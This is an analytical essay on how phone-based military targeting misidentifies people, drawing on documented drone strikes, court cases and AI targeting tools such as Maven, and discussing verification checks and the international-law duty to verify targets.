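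An approver without this bias would still be unable to see the error. Suppose an analyst prepares Hasan's nomination by hand, and the approver distrusts computers, has the whole afternoon and reads every page. The file still contains the same three reports with the same name on them, and nothing in it contradicts the nomination. In Takhar, by all accounts, analysts made the false link, not a scoring program.

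General scepticism would not help much. If the right person has the phone in about 83 per cent of 1,000 files, 167 files are wrong. A sceptical approver who rejects 200 files but can't tell the good from the bad will reject only about 33 of the wrong ones. That leaves about 133 wrong files among the 800 approved, still 17 per cent. The approver saves lives by authorising fewer attacks, but each remaining attack is as likely as before to be aimed at the wrong person.

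The reports on Minab show how easily people confuse the two problems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, cites a Bloomberg investigation that said an unreleased Pentagon review blamed overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. Such reviewers could have studied the information they had carefully and still missed the error. If commanders ignored the platform's alerts, as CNN's sources said, they were hardly trusting it too much, since the alerts were prompts to check.

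Haste makes both problems worse. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every minute and a half. Planners must have prepared many of these targets before the war, so that interval was not the time available to review each one. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. Defense One likewise concludes from the school strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate the steps.

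Extra time corrects automation bias if people use it to reconsider the information they have, but catching an attribution error requires getting more information. An approver with enough authority can do this by asking who last confirmed the phone's user, when and from what evidence, and by refusing to sign until someone answers. The approver therefore remains responsible for the decision, even though the error isn't visible in the file. B., under pressure for more targets, was in a weaker position to ask.

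## How wrong identifications come to light

An error that an approver cannot see in the file seldom comes to light after the strike, because killing the wrong person leaves much the same signs as killing the right one. Suppose that Hasan, the invented militant, has given his phone to his brother, and an air force bombs the brother's car. The phone goes silent, just as it would have if Hasan had been carrying it. Analysts who were 83 per cent sure that Hasan had the phone have learned nothing new about who had it, but the file now looks finished. Hasan may well stay off phones for months, and when he does make a call, he will use a phone that the agency has not tied to him.

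A phone may go silent even if no bomb hit it. The Intercept (2023) reports that mobile phones in rural Somalia often fail because the militant group al-Shabaab forces the local carrier to suspend service.

An agency that keeps looking after a strike can find better evidence. If analysts listened to the family's calls, they might hear Hasan's mother mourning his brother. US forces in Afghanistan made checks of this kind. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, part of the Drone Papers, reports that confirming a target's death could take days of monitoring communications and talking to informants. The source of the leaked documents, who had worked on such missions, said that none of these methods was always right. These checks also need informants near the site, and the US had far more of them in northeastern Afghanistan than in Yemen or Somalia.

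### Enemies by default

The way an army records the dead can permanently hide a mistake. According to the same source, the US military labelled people killed in these strikes "enemy killed in action" (EKIA) unless evidence showed otherwise. Usually nobody was in a position to prove that a dead man of fighting age had not been a combatant.

This is one person's account, but the documents on a strike in Kunar province show the label in use. On 30 October 2012, the military requested permission to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, and rated its confidence between nine and ten out of ten. Within a week, a drone was filming a man at a compound where Munib was known to sleep. Analysts matched the picture to signals linked to Munib, and the drone killed the man. The report on the strike counted him as an enemy killed in action, although confirmation that he was Munib, called the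 "jackpot", was still pending.

Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. NATO may have been disguising the drone strike, or the drone may have killed somebody else and a later operation found Munib. The Intercept could not determine which. If the drone killed somebody else, nothing in the published documents suggests that anyone changed the label.

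US Africa Command, which runs the strikes in Somalia, seems to have used a similarly loose standard. In one internal review, the command classified the dead as terrorists because of unexplained "circumstantial factors", according to The Intercept (2019). One of the dead was apparently not even "associated with" al-Shabaab.

Such records can mislead the people who rely on them. If 20 of 100 strikes kill the wrong person and the army discovers three of these mistakes, its records will show a success rate of 97 per cent. Approvers who consult them will trust the next file more than they should, and analysts will have no reason to change the method that produced the other 17 errors.

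### Counting bodies and counting targets

The most quoted figures in the Drone Papers come from Operation Haymaker, a US campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Kunar and Nuristan. From January 2012 to February 2013, its airstrikes killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots. The documents give more detail for five months of 2012:

| | Ground raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
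| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| People captured | 61 | – |
| Success rate in the documents | 48% | 70% |

The military calculated the success rate by dividing jackpots by missions, so the other people killed did not affect it. At least 136 of the 155 people killed in the airstrikes, or 88 per cent, were not the intended targets.

Most of these people were near the target, or near the place where the attackers thought he was, and nobody had taken them for him. The 88 per cent figure is therefore not a rate of misidentification. Some may have been fighters; according to the source cited in Fortune (2015), those killed beside the targets were not necessarily all innocent civilians. Recording a farmer who died beside a commander as an enemy is an error about the farmer's status, made after his death. It does not show that the army was wrong about whose phone it had followed.

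Looking for attribution errors requires counting targets. The source said that every mission began as an attempt to find one person, so 27 airstrikes had 27 targets, and eight of the strikes apparently did not produce a jackpot. In those eight, the attackers may have killed the wrong person, or the target may have left early, survived, or died without anyone being able to confirm it. Some of the 19 jackpots may also have been false, since the military would have counted the Takhar strike as a jackpot. The number of strikes with an attribution error could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than eight.

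### Men who died more than once

The human rights group Reprieve tried to measure failed strikes in *You Never Die Twice* (2014). The report identified 41 men in Pakistan and Yemen whom the US had reportedly targeted or killed more than once between November 2002 and August 2014. Up to 1,147 people may have died in the attempts to kill them. At least seven of the men were probably still alive when Reprieve published the report, and an eighth had died of natural causes.

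In many cases where the target survived, the attackers probably hadn't mistaken anyone else for him, although Reprieve asks who "filled the body bag" in his place. On 14 February 2009, for example, drones struck a car and three compounds in South Waziristan, one of which the Pakistani Taliban's leader, Baitullah Mehsud, reportedly used for gatherings. Mehsud survived. Reprieve says the strike killed an eight-year-old boy, Noor Syed, as he slept in a nearby courtyard, and 30 other villagers. The attackers may have been wrong about where Mehsud was, or known that he might be absent, but they almost certainly didn't mistake the boy for him.

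Two invented cases show why the death toll is a poor guide to misidentification. In the first, an air force bombs a commander's house three times, killing ten people each time, but the commander is among the dead only the third time. The strikes kill 29 other people without any misidentification. In the second, an attribution error leads to a missile strike that kills one person, a student walking alone with a fighter's old SIM card.

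Reprieve's list also depends on press reports, and three-quarters of those it used relied on military or intelligence officials, usually anonymous. Reprieve included a strike if even one report said that a man was either the target or among the dead. A false rumour of a militant's death could therefore lead it to count a strike aimed at someone else as a failed attempt on that militant. US officials called the reported death of the militant commander Ilyas Kashmiri in September 2009 a "huge loss" for the insurgents, but he was alive. The count is better evidence that officials often did not know whom they had killed than of how often they targeted the wrong person.

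Reprieve found one case of mistaken identity through its own inquiries in Pakistan. At least three strikes targeted a man who shared his name with a militant on the US target list, and the third killed him. Security services then held his brother for almost a year and pressed him to say that the dead man had been the militant, but he refused. Weeks after the brother's release, another strike killed the militant. Reprieve withheld the names and the location to protect the family, so nobody else can check the story. Reprieve also does not say whether the attackers had followed a phone.

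### What exposed the errors

A failed strike usually first comes to light when the intended target turns out to be alive. Qassim al-Raimi, a leader of al-Qaeda in Yemen, appeared in a video in December 2013 after six reported attempts on his life. The target's survival shows that the strike failed, but proving an attribution error also requires evidence that the attackers mistook the person they killed for the target. Investigators had both pieces of evidence in the Takhar case, because Amin turned up alive and the military had said that the man it killed was Amin.

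Relatives can often supply the dead person's name. The Intercept investigated a US strike in Somalia in which the attackers mistook a woman and a child for an adult man. Seven members of the victims' family told a reporter in Mogadishu who they were, though the Pentagon had doubted that anyone would ever find out. Relatives are much more reliable about who a dead man was than about whether he was a militant. They have reasons to deny that he was one, so their word on his innocence needs checking.

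The strike of 29 August 2021 in Kabul shows how quickly a mistake can emerge when reporters can reach the site. A drone fired a missile at the white Toyota Corolla of Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, as he arrived home, killing him, two other men and seven children. According to *The Man the U.S. Didn't Mean to Kill in Afghanistan* (Mahr, 2021), a bombing at the airport three days earlier had killed 13 US troops and more than 100 Afghans, and the military had intelligence that the group responsible would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack.

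No public account suggests that a phone led the drone to him. Those watching on video misread his errands, but the mistake began when an accurate report about one person was linked to another, much as a fighter's call records can become attached to whoever buys the SIM card. Lieutenant General Said, who reviewed the strike, said he had no reason to question the intelligence itself. In Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, he says the failure was probably in its "correlation" to "a specific house" and car.

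The military at first described large secondary explosions as evidence that the car had contained a bomb, and General Mark Milley called the strike "righteous". Both claims were discredited within weeks. Kabul had many international journalists, and photographers were at the house the next day. Ahmadi had also worked for 15 years for a nutrition charity based in California, so his colleagues could explain to the foreign press what he had been doing at each stop. About three weeks after the strike, General Kenneth McKenzie admitted that the military had thought it had a good lead and had been wrong.

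Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that the military changed its account of the Kabul strike only because outsiders had investigated the strike more thoroughly than it had (*No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*). He estimated that the US had carried out 350 to 400 drone strikes in Pakistan alone for which the public has no documentary evidence.

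Access to the strike site would help less in a case involving a phone resold at a market. Reporters in Kabul knew what the military believed about the car because officials had announced it. If an army does not say whom it meant to kill, a family may know who died but not why. The army might have targeted the dead man because of his own calls or those of the phone's previous owner, or it might have been targeting someone near him. The SIM card could settle the question, but the strike may have destroyed it.

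### Two journalists in court

People who suspect they are on a target list could in principle expose an error before a strike kills them. In March 2017, Ahmad Zaidan, whom SKYNET had scored highly, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in rebel-held Syria, sued US officials and agencies in Washington. Both denied any part in terrorism. They asked the courts to declare their presumed listing unlawful and to stop the government from targeting them without a fair procedure.

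| Date | Court | Decision | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2018 | District court | Dismissed Zaidan's case but let three of Kareem's six claims continue | Zaidan lacked standing |
| 24 September 2019 | District court | Dismissed the rest of Kareem's case | State secrets privilege |
| 15 January 2021 | Court of Appeals | Set aside the 2019 ruling and ordered dismissal on another ground | Kareem lacked standing |
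| November 2021 | Supreme Court | Refused to hear the case | None given |

To have standing, plaintiffs must show a real or imminent injury that the defendant is causing. Zaidan relied on the leaked slides to show this. The district court accepted that he was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists but found nothing connecting that list to a list of people to kill, which was a fair reading of the slides. He had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the US had attacked. Zaidan did not appeal.

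Kareem narrowly escaped five explosions in the summer of 2016. His lawyers wanted to know whether the US had targeted him, on what facts and by what process, and whether it had launched the attacks. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called his need for this information "unquestionably strong", but ruled that the state secrets privilege was absolute once the government had properly invoked it. The government argued that even confirming or denying that someone was a target could help that person evade attack. During settlement talks, it had offered to review a written statement from Kareem. He declined and asked to see the information it already had so that he could rebut it.

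The appeals court did not decide whether the privilege applied. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, Henderson (2021) wrote for the court that Kareem had not plausibly shown that any of the five attacks was American or aimed at him in particular. Several air forces were bombing Idlib and Aleppo that summer, and the Syrian government had more obvious reasons to attack a news organisation that interviewed its enemies. Kareem's lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain what kind of missile had destroyed his colleagues' vehicle. Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* (2021) reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, which left the ruling in place.

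Henderson's reasoning about the five explosions is persuasive, and Kareem may have been wrong about who caused them. But the rulings show how little a lawsuit can reveal. A plaintiff needs evidence of being a target to establish standing, the government holds that evidence, and the district court would not have made the government disclose it even to a plaintiff with standing. No judge publicly decided whether either man was on a list, let alone whether the intelligence on him was right. Someone whose only connection with a militant is a second-hand handset would have an even weaker case than Zaidan, who had a slide with his name on it as evidence.

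### Somalia before and after Maven

Outsiders also struggle to find out what part software played in a strike. The image-recognition software from the Pentagon's Project Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a study by The Intercept and Airwars, compares the two years before its arrival with the two years after. The figures are Airwars' counts of alleged US strikes, as Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises them:

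| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilians killed per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The remaining 19 deaths reflect the rise in that average to 0.52.

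Maven may have contributed to both changes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But the study lists other causes: the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve them, and made more use of private contractors. According to The Intercept (2020), the rules were loosened in March 2017, when the administration dropped the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. That was nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under the new rules. Comparing the two periods cannot separate Maven's effect from the effects of the other causes.

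To measure AI's effect on accuracy, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The study concludes that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible". It finds no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate, but its figures do not show that AI made it less accurate either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version that Airwars published, adds that the number of strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is also secret. In Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a helicopter attack killed two farm workers in it and maimed a third. Maven's role in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

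The military itself may be unable to tell whether software contributed to a wrong identification. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official said at the time that algorithms had helped to identify the targets of that night's strikes. When reporters asked about al-Rawi, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, and then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was one of those the official had described. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that Airwars read hundreds of the military's reviews of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. If reviewers don't examine the software's role, they can't tell its designers what it got wrong.

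The official record on Somalia has since become thinner. The US carried out at least 104 airstrikes there in the first 11 months of 2026, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, but Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Even before that, the two sides' totals were far apart. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US action has killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, whereas US forces have confirmed five deaths. (The study's minimum for four years, 104, is higher than the bottom of this range for the whole campaign, so it presumably includes reports that Airwars considers weaker.)

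### How often it happens

Nobody has published a rate of attribution errors for any campaign, and the armed forces may not know their own error rates. The Somali figures cover civilian deaths from every cause, and Maven recognises objects in pictures, not the users of phones. The people who ran the one reported test of Lavender may not have checked who was carrying the phones.

The best evidence that these errors recur is still the testimony of the Israeli officer B. and the former JSOC drone operator. They served in different armed forces about a decade apart and described similar failures, but neither said how many there were.

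Publicly documented cases are too few and too unusual to show how often wrong identifications happen. The two clearest cases in which attackers took one man for another are the Takhar strike and the case of Reprieve's unnamed Pakistani. Two known cases imply about eight such errors in total if one in four comes to light, and about 400 if one in 200 does. Some errors are also much more likely to be exposed than others. Zabet Amanullah was a public figure with friends among foreign researchers, and the man he was mistaken for agreed to meet one of those researchers. A shepherd with a borrowed phone, killed in a valley that reporters cannot reach, would probably have been recorded as an enemy killed in action.

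## Which checks could catch the error, and what the law asks

Attribution errors rarely come to light after a strike, so an army has to catch them beforehand. A check can catch such an error only if its result would probably be different with someone else holding the phone. The table applies this test to six checks an army could make on Hasan, the invented militant who may have given his phone to his brother.

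| Check | Would the result differ if the brother had the phone? | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the speaker's voice to a known sample of Hasan's | Usually | Relatives who sound alike, and a handover after the call | Getting a reliable sample and waiting for a call |
| Seeing the person's face | Yes, if the picture is clear | A target who leaves afterwards | Getting a camera or an observer close enough |
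| Asking someone who knows Hasan | Yes, if the question is who has the phone | Lies and old news | Time, and danger to the informant |
| Dating the link between phone and person | No, but an old date shows that another check is due | Links that were wrong from the start | Very little |
| Searching for contradicting facts | Sometimes | A handover that leaves no trace | Some analysts' time |
| Auditing random files against the raw records | Yes, for the files in the sample | Errors in all the other files | Hours per file, and keeping the records |

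No army appears to have published error rates for any of these checks, so the rates in the calculations below are illustrative.

### Matching the voice

Speaker recognition software reduces a recording to numbers that describe the voice, does the same with a sample known to be the target's, and scores how similar they are. As with SKYNET, someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose that 10 per cent of phones are in the wrong hands, and that the voice match rejects 90 per cent of the wrong holders and 5 per cent of the right ones. For 1,000 nominated people, the result is:

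| | Before the check | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person has the phone | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Someone else has it | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Share with the wrong person | 10% | | 1.2% |

About 1 per cent of the approved targets are still wrong, compared with about 7 per cent after the check for a male voice. However, the army also rejects 45 people it had identified correctly. It can try again when they next make a call, but retries also give the wrong holders more chances to pass. If the army allows three attempts and the errors are independent, 27 of the 100 wrong holders will pass at least once, and about 3 per cent of the approved targets will be wrong.

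Voice matching may be much less accurate on recordings made in war. Calls are short, the line is poor, other people are talking, and a frightened or exhausted speaker may not sound like himself. Brothers often have similar voices and are among the people most likely to receive a militant's phone. If the match rejected only 60 per cent of phone holders who were not the target, and 15 per cent of those who were, 5 per cent of approved targets would be the wrong person. If it rejected only 40 per cent of those who were not the target, the figure would be about 7 per cent, no better than only checking that the speaker is a man.

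Voice matching can also fail because the sample is of the wrong person. If analysts recorded "Hasan" on his phone last month, when his brother already had it, the brother's voice will match the sample very well. They need a recording, such as a speech or an interrogation, whose speaker they have identified without relying on the phone. Agencies will often have one for a senior commander but seldom for a junior fighter.

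The best-known report of voice matching in a strike is Frenkel and Odenheimer's *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns*, published in the New York Times in April 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, Israel had trouble finding Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander in northern Gaza who had helped plan the 7 October attacks. Engineers from Unit 8200 then added AI to a tool about a decade old, and Israel used it to locate Biari by listening to his calls. Israeli intelligence also used the tool to look for hostages.

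The report is good evidence that Israel can use a voice to find someone, but one success doesn't show how often the method fails. Searching for a voice is much harder than checking who has one particular phone. The software in the example above, which accepts 10 per cent of wrong holders, would match about 100,000 of Gaza's million or so mobile subscriptions to Biari. Software that accepted one wrong voice in 1,000 would still produce about 1,000 false matches. An agency would have to narrow the search, for instance by listening only to calls from a certain district or to numbers that the commander's deputies ring.

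Analysts also need to hear the recording, or have software compare the voice, because if nobody uses a name, the words in a transcript could be either brother's. Israel's military makes such transcripts, according to Fortune (2025). They are far easier to search than recordings, and one would expose the error at once if a caller said "Karim, give me your brother."

### Faces and informants

If soldiers can see that the man in front of them is Hasan, it no longer matters who has his phone. Drones usually film from too high up and at too steep an angle for this, so the army needs a lower camera or a person nearby. It also needs a photograph of Hasan obtained without following the phone.

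Facial recognition software can compare faces faster than people can, but it makes mistakes. In Articles of War's *Military Use of Biometrics Series* (2025), Emelie Andersin of Leiden University warns that poor lighting, movement and awkward angles, all common in Gaza, make false matches more likely. Andersin also cites whistleblowers who said that facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, leading to wrongful arrests. Soldiers can question and release someone they have arrested by mistake, so an error rate that is tolerable at a checkpoint may be far too high for a strike. Andersin also points out that a match establishes who a person is, but not whether the person is a civilian or has surrendered. A match would not have helped the wool trader, whom analysts had identified correctly.

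An informant who knows Hasan could say who answers his phone. The question has to be about the phone, because "Is Hasan a fighter?" has the same answer whoever is carrying it. The informant's knowledge also has to come from somewhere other than the phone records, so that the informant can't repeat a mistake in them. A Pakistani operative quoted by Airwars described running a network of human sources and, "separately", monitoring phones.

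According to Clark, the military acted on phone monitoring "in the virtual absence of human intelligence" before the Takhar strike. Even after the strike, according to the same research, quoted by Foust, NATO saw no need to check its conclusion with human sources.

Informants can be wrong, out of date or dishonest, and some use an army to settle a feud. But even a mediocre informant helps if their mistakes are independent of the phone records. Suppose informants reject 80 per cent of phone holders who are not the target, but also 20 per cent of those who are. On their own, they would reduce the share of wrong targets from 10 per cent to just under 3. Combined with the better voice match, they would reduce it to about 0.3 per cent, but the army would delay or abandon strikes on about a quarter of the people it had identified correctly. The harm to informants may be more serious than the lost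 strikes, since an armed group that discovers them may kill them.

### Dates, contradictions and audits

The easiest measure is to put a date on the link between a phone and a person. The date won't show whether Hasan gave his phone away the next day, but an army can use it to require another check. It could refuse to strike on any link that nobody had confirmed within a set period. The period would have to suit the conditions, because one that works before an evacuation may be too long to be useful during it. If war raises the share of phones that change hands from 2 to 20 per cent a month, the chance that a link no longer holds is already about 5 per cent after a week.

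A change to a building is easier to date than a change in who carries a phone. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that Amnesty International used satellite imagery to date the wall separating the school in Minab from the naval base next door. No comparable archive shows who was carrying a phone in a given week.

Software could automatically check every file for contradictions. It would list all the numbers tied to one person and look for calls between them, or for two of the phones in use at the same time in distant towns. In Takhar, the analysts knew that Amin had been calling the number they tracked but believed that he had since acquired its SIM card, according to Clark's report as quoted by emptywheel. The software would therefore have had to look specifically for calls after the supposed handover, such as the one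 Amin described from about two days before the strike.

This check will raise false alarms. A militant may own two phones, leave one with his wife and ring her every evening. Even that alarm is useful, because it shows that somebody else has one of "his" phones. The more serious limitation is that many handovers produce no contradiction. If Hasan gives his only phone to his brother and stops using phones, there is no second number to find, so a clean result is weak evidence that Hasan still has the phone.

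In a random audit, an auditor picks files at random and uses the original recordings, registrations and call records to work out who had each phone on a given day. The auditor must not start from the name on the file, or the audit will repeat the error. An audit can stop a strike only if it happens beforehand and the file is in the sample. It mainly provides an error rate and a warning when other checks have stopped working. If auditors examined 300 files and found no mistakes, the army could be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below about 1 per cent, assuming the auditors themselves missed nothing. At four hours a file, 12 analysts working ten hours a day would need ten days.

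Audits also require an army to keep its records and employ people to review them. The US has recently moved the other way. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's civilian protection centre. According to the report, the centre shed most of its employees and abandoned a database of records while building an AI assistant to speed up its work. Senior officers had advised Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to keep the wider civilian protection programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). They report that the military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration. The death toll doesn't establish how many of those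 deaths resulted from the cuts or from mistaken identity. There is also no public sign that the centre ever audited links between phones and people, but it will be harder to start without the staff or the database.

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. Under Article 50, anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian".

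States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ten-minute voice comparison is feasible when the targeted man is asleep at home, but perhaps not when he is aiming a rocket. The duty falls on those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so it can cover both the analyst who links a phone number to a name and the person who approves the strike.

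The legal test in the articles is whether the person is a lawful target, not whether he is the man named on the file. If Hasan's brother also fights for the group, killing him in Hasan's place is an attribution error but not necessarily a breach of the law. If the brother is a civilian, the attackers may still have acted lawfully, provided they took every feasible precaution and honestly had no reason for doubt. An attribution error therefore does not prove a violation, but it is a good reason to ask which checks the attackers omitted.

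About 175 states have ratified the protocol, including Afghanistan, the United Kingdom and Palestine. The US, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The treaty was also written for wars between states, whereas most of the strikes described here took place in wars against armed groups. Where the treaty does not apply, customary law still binds states. It arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists the duty to verify as a customary rule in both kinds of war.

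The rule about doubt is less firmly established. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, call its status as customary law "unsettled" in an article for the Lieber Institute. They note that the ICRC expresses sympathy for it in its study's commentary but does not list it among the study's rules.

The US accepted a presumption of civilian status when it revised its law of war manual in July 2023. The Defense Department's general counsel explained in Just Security that the update also added a section on feasible precautions to verify a target, with examples. According to a footnote, the presumption does not subject combat to the complex rules of evidence used in court, and the department stressed that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, considered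 the change in legal interpretation significant but thought it created confusion about how to apply the new interpretation.

The department does not appear to have revised the passage since, but its staff and policies have changed. In early 2025, Hegseth confirmed that he had loosened the limits on airstrikes and raids. The Hill reports that under his directive, the people US forces target no longer have to be senior leaders of terrorist organisations. This makes verification harder, since agencies usually know less about junior members. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, and abolished the "civilian environment teams" that were meant to limit harm during operations.

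### How much doubt is too much

The treaty gives no percentage, and Nasu and Watts list several ways in which states that accept the rule apply it. The UK applies it only in cases of "substantial doubt". Denmark and Australia speak of giving people the benefit of the doubt. Norway, in its manual, weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Under this approach, a 10 per cent chance of having the wrong man might be acceptable if the target seems about to set off a bomb, but not if he is a junior fighter at home in bed.

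Critics of the US change think it places too great a burden on soldiers. Nasu and Watts argue that the treaty's drafters deliberately wrote "considered" instead of "presumed" in the rule for people, because they wanted a rule that soldiers could use, not a courtroom procedure. They read the rule as applying only when mixed indications create doubt, whereas the new manual makes protection the starting point for everyone. The manual's earlier editions warned that a presumption could encourage fighters to hide among civilians, which would put more civilians at risk. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) also calls the revision a well-intended mistake that could endanger both groups.

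These concerns are reasonable when a patrol is under fire, but much less so when analysts have followed a phone for six months and can choose the night of the attack.

None of the national formulas settles whether a known average error rate counts as doubt about each person. Suppose an army knows that 10 per cent of the phones on its list are with the wrong people, and nothing distinguishes Hasan's file from the others. The army's best estimate is then a 10 per cent chance that someone else has his phone. Under the US manual, commanders are to decide based on the information available, which includes the error rate.

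The average error rate does seem to count as evidence about each person until the army learns something that sets that person apart. A defender of the strike could reply that the legal test concerns doubt about this particular man. If doubt requires mixed indications, a file with nothing to contradict the identification raises none, whatever the average. The defender could add that every method has an error rate, including a soldier's eyesight, and that counting the average would put an army that measured its mistakes under tighter restrictions than one that never looked. But the defender's own rule favours ignorance even more, because an army could avoid doubt by leaving contradictory facts out of its files. A file without contradictions is also poor reassurance when it would look the same with the wrong person holding the phone. Whether 10 per cent is "substantial" is a separate question,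 and a lawyer could defend either answer.

Article 57 avoids this disagreement. An army that knows its error rate is 10 per cent, and could reduce it to about 1 per cent with a voice match, has not done everything feasible if it skips the match without good reason, even if 10 per cent is too little to count as doubt under Article 50. In the earlier example, the match would spare 90 people who were never the intended targets, and postpone or prevent strikes on 45 who were. Even if the average error rate is tolerable, as the officer who thought "statistically it's fine" believed, the army must still reduce it when it can easily do so. Andersin goes further and argues that, if the reports about Lavender are correct, it was unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths were foreseeable.

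### Phone data as the only basis

Human Rights Watch says a mobile phone "is not a reliable proxy for a human target". It explains that people in a war zone may suddenly change numbers or devices, so a phone's location cannot establish that a particular person is there. It also considers the location data too imprecise to use alone. Better equipment can largely solve the imprecision, but not the uncertainty about who has the phone.

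The counterargument is that armies can seldom choose certainty over phone data. In much of Yemen or Somalia, an army may have no informants, and a camera may never capture the target's face. Waiting can also lead to deaths if the target is planning an attack. According to the pre-2023 US manual, a presumption of civilian status would demand a degree of certainty that ignored "the realities of war".

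The alternatives can also be worse. Sending soldiers to a house puts them in danger, and they may have chosen the house based on bad information. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the Zero Units, Afghan strike forces that the CIA trained and oversaw, often targeted civilians because of mistaken identity or poor intelligence. Still, soldiers at a door can ask a man his name, and a captured man can prove who he is. Operation Haymaker included equal numbers of ground raids and airstrikes. The raids killed two people, and the airstrikes killed 155. The comparison is rough because the raids and airstrikes may have faced different dangers, but it gives little reason to think that airstrikes were safer for bystanders.

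The two sides partly mean different things by "phone data", which can be a call record or a voice. Suppose analysts hear a man on a live call, match his voice to a sample from an old speech, hear his mother use his name, and measure the phone's position while he is talking. All of that evidence comes from a phone, and it might identify him better than an informant would. If the strike follows within minutes, phone data alone could be a defensible basis for believing that he is holding the phone, but not that he is a militant.

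Metadata alone can rarely do as much, since the calls and movements of two brothers in one house may be nearly identical. The main exception is when the person's identity does not matter. If radar traces a rocket to an empty field and only one phone is there at that moment, whoever is carrying it is probably part of the launch crew. But then the army identifies the target by the rocket and uses the phone only to help find him.
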